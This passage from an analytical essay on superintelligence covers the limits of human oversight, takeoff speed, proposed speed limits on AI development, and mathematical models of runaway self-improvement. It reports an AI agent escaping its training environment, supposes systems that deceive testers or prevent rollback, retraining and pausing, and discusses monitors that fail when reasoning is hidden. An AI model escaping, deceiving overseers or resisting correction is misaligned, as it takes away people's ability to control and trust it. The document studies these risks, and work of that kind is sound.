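By this reasoning, a company whose AI negotiates for it can expect a good contract, but people who try to switch off a machine that has a reason to stay on can expect to lose, because they are its opponents. They may not know in advance that they are its opponents, because developers have to infer a trained model's goals from its behaviour, and two different goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

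Skill does not win from every position, though. The best chess program, left with only its king against a king and queen, loses to a beginner who has learned that one endgame. A machine with no money, no network connection and nobody willing to act for it would be in a similar position. How far people can control a machine therefore depends partly on what they give it access to. In practice, companies give their AI systems access to a lot, because a system without any is not very useful.

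### A theorem about containment

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian, Antonio Fernández Anta and colleagues tried to show mathematically that oversight must fail. They proved that no program can correctly determine, for every other program and input, whether running that program on that input would harm people.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that looked up the answer about itself and did the opposite, finishing if the answer was "never" and running for ever if the answer was "yes". Either way the answer would be wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues then reduce the halting problem to the problem of detecting harm:

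1. Suppose the harm checker works for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in a harmless simulation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes.
4. So the harm checker, applied to the new program, would settle whether T finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T, so the harm checker cannot exist.

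The theorem is correct, but it proves much less than the paper's title claims. The proof does not depend on intelligence. The same method proves that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print the letter "a", and this does not prevent people from writing useful word processors.

The theorem rules out a single method that is right about every possible program, but engineers need to check only one program at a time, and they can choose which programs to write. For example, a program might test the even numbers from four upwards and launch a missile if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To decide whether this program is dangerous, you would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. But an engineer could make the program safe without settling the conjecture, by deleting the line that launches the missile.

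A checker can also be right about every program it approves if it may reject some harmless ones. Some programming languages work this way, accepting only programs that provably finish. Researchers have also proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 9,000 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

Nobody has done anything comparable for a large AI model. One obstacle is that training sets the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and it does not arrange them to make a proof possible. The other is that nobody can write down exactly what counts as harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a definition, so their theorem does not address this second obstacle, which may be the harder one.

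### Volume

Even slow and simple work is hard to supervise if there is enough of it. Lermen imagines that AI systems have taken over AI research, with 10,000 AI researchers each producing 1,000 tokens per second, or nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for forty hours a week get through about 100 million words a day. The machines would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of AI researchers grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which Lermen assumes the world's AI computing capacity grows, the ratio would reach about a million in four years.

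The number of machines is an assumption, but the conclusion holds even if that number is very different. With a hundred AI researchers instead of 10,000, a thousand full-time readers would still see only about one word in a hundred.

The more serious objection is that supervision may not require reading everything. The director of a large laboratory does not read every notebook, and most of what an AI researcher writes is rough work that it soon discards. If people read a random sample of one passage in 10,000, they would be about 95 per cent likely to catch a fault that occurred 30,000 times, but would almost certainly miss one that occurred once. Sampling can therefore reveal repeated faults, but it offers little protection against a single decisive act by a machine that otherwise behaves well.

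The alternative is to have software summarise the work. At Lermen's ratio, one page of summary would have to cover about five million words, the length of some fifty novels. The software that wrote the summary would in effect determine what people knew about the work. Lermen adds that people become complacent and check less after the first few rounds of checks find nothing, as researchers have found with other kinds of automation. People also check less when an alarm sounds too often, and even a true alarm does not show them how to fix the problem.

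### Hard and soft takeoff

These difficulties matter more when people have less time. Suppose investigators need six months to find out why a model deceived its testers. If a new model arrives every year, developers can apply the lesson to the next one, but if one arrives every month, the model under investigation will be six generations out of date. In a hard takeoff, people cannot learn by trial and error, which is how they have made most technologies safe.

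Lermen thinks the step from human-level to strongly superhuman systems could be short enough to cause this problem. Today, when a model behaves badly, its developer can return to an earlier version, retrain it or pause. Lermen worries that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could prevent all three. Because the concern is about a single failure that people could not undo, a long record of smaller failures that they did undo is only partial evidence against it.

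In a soft takeoff people would have time to correct mistakes, but they might not use it. They could lose control gradually, through a long series of reasonable decisions to check a little less. A company that drops one layer of review saves money, and its rivals follow. After some years nobody can do without the systems or explain in detail how they work. In this version people lose control mainly because they become complacent and there is too much to check, and speed hardly matters.

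A soft takeoff does provide warnings. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. OpenAI said the pause had "a real competitive cost". The episode is evidence that such systems get out, and also that people can still notice and stop. It is less encouraging that the decision to stop depended on one company's willingness to fall behind.

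### Whether control requires understanding

The premise that people cannot control what they cannot understand is the weakest part of the argument, and critics have disputed it on several grounds.

One objection is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Recovering two large prime numbers from their product may take months, but anyone with a computer can multiply them and confirm the result at once. Mathematicians can also have a small, trusted program check every line of a proof. People can then know that a theorem is true before they understand why, which matters now that AI models write proofs faster than mathematicians can digest them. They still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant, just as Wiener said people must make sure that a machine's purpose is the one they want.

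This works well when the task has a clear test, but badly when the question is whether something is free of faults. A single example proves that a program has a security flaw, while proving that it has none requires ruling out every possibility. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes how to alter a compiler, the program that turns readable code into instructions for the machine, so that it secretly adds a way in to any login program and passes the same change on to every later compiler. A reviewer could read all the source code and find nothing wrong. Lermen makes a related point about AI research, where a test score will show whether a new model is more capable but no comparable score shows whether it is honest, so the easiest checks are the ones that contribute least to control.

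A broader objection is that people already control many things they do not understand. Riders control horses. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century with only a rough idea of how they work. A minister with no scientific training can direct a department full of physicists. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people can limit what an AI system can do through ordinary engineering, such as restricted access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, none of which requires the operator to be as clever as the system.

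The examples are good, but a superintelligence might differ from them in important ways. An anaesthetic works the same way from year to year, so doctors can build on their experience with it, whereas experience with one AI model may not apply to its successor. A horse doesn't try to deceive its rider, but a superintelligence might. The physicists might also try to deceive the minister, but she can turn to auditors, courts and rival physicists who are about as clever as they are. Wiener had considered a case without such help, in which a Greek philosopher was enslaved by a less intelligent Roman. He thought the philosopher must often have directed his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. These comparisons suggest that people can control what they do not understand if it stays much the same, or if they have capable and independent help.

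AI itself could provide the help. Lermen describes Google DeepMind's plan for layers of supervision, in which monitors that are cheap to run read everything and pass doubtful cases up to more capable ones. If the monitors passed on one in a million of Lermen's trillion tokens, six or seven people could read those in a working day, but the plan would work only if the monitors passed on the right ones.

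Lermen replies that alignment research is still trying to produce a reliable automated overseer, so a plan that relies on one assumes part of the solution. This is a real difficulty, but the plan is not simply circular, because a monitor has a narrower job than the system it watches and people can test it on cases where they already know the answer. The monitor can also be an older model that people have studied for longer. However, a monitor trained in much the same way as the system it watches may have the same blind spots. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning also works only if the model reasons in writing, and Lermen cites several lines of research that would move the reasoning into a form nobody can read. Researchers have begun to run experiments that test how well a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system.

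The remaining objection is that the world changes slowly. The philosopher Max More argued in *Singularity Meets Economy* (1998) that a superintelligence would still have to work through existing human organisations to change anything physical, so the old rules would not disappear overnight or even within years. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about AI in general. They distinguish between the invention of a method, its use in products, and the spread of those products, which they expect to take decades because people and institutions have to change their habits. Factories, for example, took about forty years to reorganise around electric power. In fields such as medicine, safety rules slow the spread further.

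These delays are a strong objection to the idea that everything would change within a week of the first superintelligence, but a weaker objection to the idea that people would lose control. AI companies can put a new model to work on their own research the day they finish it, without waiting for customers, regulators or construction. Software also spreads much faster than electric motors did. And many of the delays are human decisions that people can reverse. For example, a hospital that requires a doctor to review every diagnosis can drop the rule, and will be under pressure to do so if the reviews are expensive and rarely find errors. The delays do give people time to react, as long as people keep them in place.

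### Keeping the gap small

Others accept that people could not control machines far more capable than themselves, and conclude that nobody should build such machines yet. By the end of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing for some version of this, while their companies continued to build more capable models.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November 2026, gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes OpenAI's two principles. One is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Constantin, the limits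 could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

The post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism of the first principle is fair, at least until someone specifies a number. The second principle has more substance because it would put the burden of proof on the developer.

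Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's post. In it, he rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under the terms quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), a developer that produced a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

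As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier-advancing model in research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A fixed wait has little effect when each generation takes many months, but it has more as generations get shorter. If it applied to every improvement, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait at most six. Under either rule, the steps could not keep halving in length, as they do in Solomonoff's series. The wait is therefore best suited to preventing the fastest takeoffs. But Amodei's version applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements.

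Critics think the wait is much too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that self-improvement would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. The delay would be smaller still in Lifland's model, where 14-day waits throughout the takeoff would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would put off the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are median results with wide uncertainty. The delays are modest partly because a company can keep using its previous model while it waits.

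Lifland, who works for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a longer delay. He thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows. His disagreement with Amodei is largely about how close researchers are to knowing how to make superintelligence safe. A domestic speed limit might give them enough time if they need one year, but it would not if they need ten.

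Legislators have begun to draft rules of both kinds. The news site Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time compared with the waits that Amodei proposes. A California bill of December 2026, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would act sooner. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain, from April 2027 it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may spend on AI research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. (They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.)

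The cap on research computing matters because a limit on intelligence would leave two of the three problems, volume and speed, in place. Ten thousand copies of a model no cleverer than a good engineer would still write more than people could read, and write it faster. OpenAI's proposal deals mainly with depth. Dealing with volume requires a limit on how many copies may work on AI research, or on how much computing power they may use.

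Altman returned to the subject in a podcast released on 6 December. According to Sanders, he wants governments to cap how far AI models may exceed human intelligence, so that people can still follow what is happening and predict fairly well what comes next. In *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes him as calling for "common limits" on the speed and extent of full self-improvement. It matters that the limits are common, since a limit that binds only one company mostly helps its competitors. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) had already called, in *Built for broad benefit*, for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. Under the same plan, OpenAI would build an automated AI researcher, and AI systems might do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

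Altman described the need for a limit as a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist", but he does not expect the limit to be permanent, because he thinks people will get smarter. A limit on the gap between people and machines would allow machines to advance as people did. But human brains change slowly, so most of the gain would have to come from better tools, and the best tools would be AI systems. If people need one AI system to follow what another is doing, they again face the problem of how to check the system they rely on.

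### How to measure the gap

A rule about how far AI may get ahead of people needs a way to measure the gap. A week before OpenAI's post, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He suggests that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

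To calculate it, take a text of *N* tokens and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning that on average it was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7 if the logarithm is the natural one.

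The measure has the advantage of being a single number that developers can compute before they release a model or even finish training it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers it to a count of computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which such a count would not capture.

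Perplexity has a serious problem as a measure of the distance between machines and people, though, because predicting text is not what makes people capable. Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger, Lawrence Chan and a colleague tested people on this task in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) and found that they did worse than even quite small models. By this measure, machines overtook people years ago, when the machines still could not do most office jobs. Perplexity can rank models against each other, but someone would have to decide by other means which score would put a model too far ahead of people.

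The score also depends on the text used to calculate it. OpenAI uses its internal source code, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, and another company's model might do worse simply because the code is unfamiliar. Perplexity also describes a model at the end of its initial training. Developers then train it further on particular tasks, give it tools and let it use more computing time to answer, all of which can make it much more capable. A company that had reached the permitted score could put its effort into these later stages.

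Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. He notes that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected experts' definitions of intelligence and found about seventy, no two of which quite agreed. If Brock is right, a limit on how much smarter than people AI may be has no clear meaning. Limits on waiting times or computing power avoid this objection because days and processors are easy to count, but they restrict how fast AI improves, not how much it can eventually improve.

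It may be better to measure oversight directly, which is close to what OpenAI suggests for its first threshold. A developer could plant known faults in a model's work and record what share reviewers find, using their usual tools, before the work goes into service. If reviewers found nine out of ten last year and six out of ten this year, people are falling behind on that kind of work, however intelligent the model is. A regulator could forbid the next step up until the figure recovered. This test would be easier to explain to a legislature than perplexity. But people, or models they already trust, have to invent the faults, so a good score would show only that reviewers can catch the kinds of mistakes somebody has thought of.

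## Mathematical models of runaway improvement

The time people have to study one AI model before the next arrives depends on how quickly AI improves and whether the improvement keeps speeding up. Good and Vinge argued about this in words. Others have used equations. With equations, a modeller has to state exactly how much each improvement helps with the next. Equations can show which assumptions would produce an intelligence explosion, but not that one will happen. A true mathematical singularity requires stronger assumptions than very fast improvement does.

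### One equation, three kinds of growth

Most of the models build on a single equation. Let *A* be the ability of AI systems, on whatever scale the modeller chooses. Then

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

The sign ^ means "to the power of", *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* measures how strongly present ability affects further progress. If *r* is 1, doubling ability doubles the rate of improvement. If *r* is 2, doubling ability quadruples it.

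Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year. With *r* at 0.5, ability reaches 36 after ten years. It keeps rising, but every exponential curve eventually overtakes it, as happens for any *r* below 1. With *r* at exactly 1, growth is exponential, and ability reaches about 22,000 in ten years. With *r* at 2, ability becomes infinite after one year.

That date comes from adding up the time each small gain takes. At ability *A* the rate of improvement is *A*², so a tiny gain d*A* takes d*A*/*A*² years. Adding these times from ability 1 up to level *X* gives 1 − 1/*X* years. This total approaches one year as *X* grows without limit, so the blow-up date is exactly one year after the start. Solving for ability after *t* years gives *A* = 1/(1 − *t*), the function Walsh used to illustrate a mathematical singularity.

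In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) worked out the date for other exponents. If the exponent is 1 + 1/*n*, the singularity comes after *n* years. An exponent of 1.1 gives ten years, 1.01 gives a hundred, and 1 gives no singularity. A small error in measuring *r* near 1 therefore greatly changes the forecast.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gave a reason to expect an exponent as high as 2. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor. While people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Once computers produce the knowledge, it accumulates in proportion to their speed, so speed increases at a rate proportional to its square.

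Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote that such infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". The serious claim is that ability might follow such a curve long enough to matter before something the equation leaves out slows it down.

### AI in the economics of research

Most recent models borrow their account of research from economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology:

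rate of improvement = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1 in Jones's theory, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make only about 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent β, which is above zero, allows for ideas becoming harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. A fixed number of researchers would therefore produce slower-than-exponential growth. Jones attributes the exponential growth that economists observe to exponential growth in the population, and therefore in the number of researchers.

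AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out what follows if AI does all the research. The supply of research labour is then *C* × *A*, where *C* is computing power and *A* now stands for efficiency, the amount of research that the software gets out of each unit of computing power. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

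rate of improvement = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays constant, this reduces to the standard equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β, and leads to a singularity whenever λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2. If the values are swapped, *r* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. The equation already includes falling research productivity, Thorstad's main evidence against an explosion, as β. This decline prevents explosive growth only if it is at least as strong as the benefit of the extra labour.

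The symbol *r* means different things in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, but many others use it for the ratio λ/β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they can differ widely. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 3. In a period of steady growth, the ratio, called the returns ratio from here on, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour.

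*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) uses central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The exponent and the ratio then both come to about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. The estimate for λ is above Jones's limit. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6, whereas duplicated work would make progress less than double. Solomonoff had offered a reason to expect this of machines. He thought the parts of one large machine could share everything they knew in full detail, whereas human scientists have to explain themselves in words. He may be right, but an estimate that depends on this is less secure than one within Jones's limit.

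### An explosion from software alone

The research group Forethought has used this framework to ask whether AI could improve explosively without new chips. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts with AI systems that can do all of AI research and development. The paper argues that soon after such systems exist, companies could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers. Progress would jump to a faster pace, and the remaining question is whether it would then keep accelerating.

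They estimate the returns ratio by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. If efficiency had tripled while the number of researchers doubled, the ratio would be about 1.6. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the ratio above 1. On this estimate, the first fully automated researchers could create far more advanced AI within months, without any more chips.

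One weakness of the estimate is that it attributes all the improvement to researchers, even though their computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the gains may have come from running more experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would not provide those gains. Forethought treats limited computing power as a serious obstacle, along with training runs that last months, but replies that better algorithms have already made experiments and training cheaper and could continue to do so. A software explosion is therefore possible, but whether it happens depends on how long these savings continue.

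Another difficulty is that every estimate of this kind comes from a period when people did the research and both sides of the ratio grew fairly steadily, and an explosion would be very different. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the returns to research outside steady growth among the quantities that still need to be measured.

The equation also treats a thousand mediocre researchers as interchangeable with a few brilliant ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and rejects this as implausible. Its own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.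 In this model, greater efficiency cannot make up for a task that no copy of the AI can do.

Ord similarly cautions that a model in which *A* measures efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the supply of researchers grows without limit but none of them becomes more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. That is reasonable if they can do every part of the job from the start, but otherwise progress might be slower than the model implies.

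### Growth that accelerates for ever without blowing up

In the standard equation, any growth that outruns every exponential also reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of raising *A* to a power. He replaces *kA*^*r* with a general rule *f*(*A*), which gives the rate of improvement at each level of ability. The time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is then

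∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*)

A singularity occurs if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. The rate of improvement must also stay above zero at every level of ability, or ability would stop growing. Growth is superexponential if *f*(*A*)/*A* eventually rises above every constant, which is a weaker condition.

The rule *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A* meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. If ability starts at 2 and time is measured in years, ability reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. The growth rate keeps rising, but ability remains finite at all times. This rule could apply if *A* is the number of automated researchers and each contributes a little more as that number grows, because they learn from one another. Ord found that Kurzweil had preferred this rule to powers of *A*, partly because Kurzweil could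 not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Few rules produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Raising log *A* to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity, while a little duplicated work could make growth slower than exponential. Ord says he would have considered this intermediate case little more than an interesting footnote if the equations had not left something out.

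### Generation time

AI developers have to finish a model before they can use it to build another, so improvement comes in rounds. The equations instead treat improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain immediately sped up the search for the next.

If ability in the earlier example with *r* at 2 rises by *A*² once a year instead of continuously, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. Ability became infinite after one year in the continuous version, but with yearly rounds it always stays finite, because only finitely many rounds have taken place by any date and each has added a finite amount.

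A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord's theorem states that there is one exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many ever-shorter steps.
2. Ability grows past every bound as the rounds continue.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds of improvement fit in before any given date, so ability is still finite then. If the times have a finite total and ability grows without limit over the rounds, all the rounds finish by a definite date, and ability passes every level before then.

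For successive generations of machines to produce a mathematical singularity, the generation times must add up to a finite total and capability must grow without limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, but the total of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, grows without limit, even though these times also shrink towards zero. Vinge's claim that each generation would arrive on a still shorter time scale is therefore too weak to imply a mathematical singularity. Chalmers's proportionality thesis guarantees only the growth in capability, because it concerns how much better each machine is than the last, not how long each takes to build.

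The theorem oddly implies that a process without a singularity can be much harder to keep up with than one with a singularity. In one of Ord's examples, generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies ability, *A*, by 2^*A*. In his other example, generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, and the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to ability. Only the second process has a singularity. But if both start from an ability of 1 and time is measured in years, then after four rounds, or just over two years, ability in the first is a number 620 digits long. In the second it is about 3, and the singularity is still nearly a century away.

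Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. In his examples of feedback loops, inventing a successor to the lithography that prints today's best chips might take decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and an AI agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds. But that software is a small part of what makes the agent good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a different mathematical model, also finds that the length of the development cycle limits amplification once research is fast enough. Rising difficulty can later end the amplification.

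### Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum

The simplest test of Ord's point is a series that he and Chalmers credit to Solomonoff. Successive doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, six months and so on. After *n* doublings, 4 − 4/2^*n* years have passed, so infinitely many doublings would be complete by year 4.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a chip factory needs that long to change over.

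| Speed, compared with the start | Year reached, no minimum | Year reached, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times | 3 | 3 |
| 8 times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 32 times | 3.875 | 4 |
| 1,024 times | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| About a million times | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

The two versions are identical for the first 3.75 years. After that, computer speed keeps doubling every three months in the version with a minimum doubling time, which is ordinary exponential growth. At year 4, when the original series reaches infinity, computers in this version are 32 times as fast as at the start.

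The growth is still very fast. Speed rises sixteenfold each year, an improvement that would have taken eight years at the original pace.

The tidy series is a retelling of Solomonoff's paper, which used a pair of equations. In them, the growth of the research community depends on how much people spend on AI, and the cost of computing falls faster as the community grows. He measured time from the point when the artificial researchers matched the human ones in capacity. If the yearly budget could buy another whole community at the starting price, the equations reached infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget they took 11 years, and with a hundredth only about 21. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and expected at least a hundredfold growth in the 11-year case.

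Ord recounts that Moravec later found speed does not have to double with each generation. A singularity still occurs if the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only *n* times as fast. If there is a minimum time per generation, none of these versions produces a singularity.

Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might unfold if generation time has a minimum. Growth is exponential while people do the research, then becomes superexponential as AI takes over and the generation time falls. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it finally levels off as ability approaches some ceiling. The ceiling might be the physical limit of intelligence, or the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop far short of the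 omniscient machine that some discussions assume.

### Several feedback loops at once

Besides improving its own software, AI could design better chips, and the wealth it produced could pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in the others. For growth to become superexponential in this model, the technological feedback between sectors and the economic feedback from higher output must together be stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas.

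Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can produce accelerating growth together, as a simplified case with two sectors shows. Suppose that 10 per cent more research labour eventually makes software 6 per cent more efficient. If AI does the research, this is equivalent to 6 per cent more labour, which makes software about 3.6 per cent more efficient. The next gain is about 2 per cent, and the process fades. Now suppose that the same extra labour also makes chips 6 per cent faster. The automated researchers run on the software and the chips together, so the first round adds about 12 per cent to the supply of labour. That is more than the initial 10 per cent, so each round is larger than the last.

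Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. When they assumed full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. This result also assumes that the returns seen in recent trends will hold far outside the observed range. Because a singularity requires generation times that shrink towards zero, any minimum generation time would instead lead to a period of very fast but finite growth.

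They also report that the result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This partially answers Thorstad, because a bottleneck limits the speed-up less and less if AI keeps taking over parts of it. The answer fails if the remaining work is waiting for a factory or a clinical trial, which automated thought cannot shorten.

How likely the loops are to sustain acceleration is a matter of judgement at this stage. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance at about 50 per cent for software alone, 65 per cent for chip technology alone and 80 per cent for chip production alone. Software is the fastest loop and chip production the slowest, but these estimates concern whether a loop would accelerate, not how fast it would run. A loop that takes years to complete could accelerate and still leave people plenty of time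 to respond. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress at the recent rate into one year.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* argues that when companies share or copy improvements, the industry can become self-amplifying even if no single company is. A regulator who measured each company separately could therefore miss self-amplification across the industry.

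### How early anyone could tell

Ord's analysis implies that no finite stretch of data can show in advance whether growth will be singular, because that depends on what happens at every future level of ability. For example, if AI improved by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, its growth would be accelerating. But if the pattern continued, ability would grow roughly as *e*^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, which is finite on every date. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, because these strongly affect the outcome.

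Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, assume that the standard equation holds and ask how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and more often as ability rises. Whether there is a singularity still depends on the returns ratio being above 1, but the randomness replaces the single blow-up date with a range of possible dates.

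The width of the range depends on whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones. Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' estimates and start at a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. They assume ideal conditions for the observer, who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both how often improvements used to arrive and how much faster they would come if growth were accelerating. The observer must be right 95 per cent of the time. Times in the table are in months.

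| Size of each improvement | Blow-up date (90 per cent range) | Average wait before the observer can tell | Average time then left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 per cent | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer can spot a trend earlier when improvements are small, because there are more waiting times to compare. If each improvement raises ability by 1 per cent, the observer needs 130 of them to see the trend, at which point most of the time still remains. If each one doubles ability, the observer needs nine, and by then ability has grown 512-fold and under two months remain on average. A real observer would do worse, because outsiders see papers and product launches, often late, and nobody agrees on what counts as one improvement.

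Even someone who knew every parameter could not narrow the forecast much as the date approached. With doubling-sized steps, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. To be 95 per cent sure of completing a response that takes a year, people would have to begin while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. In this example it is 4.5 months at the outset, so they could not be that sure even if they began immediately.

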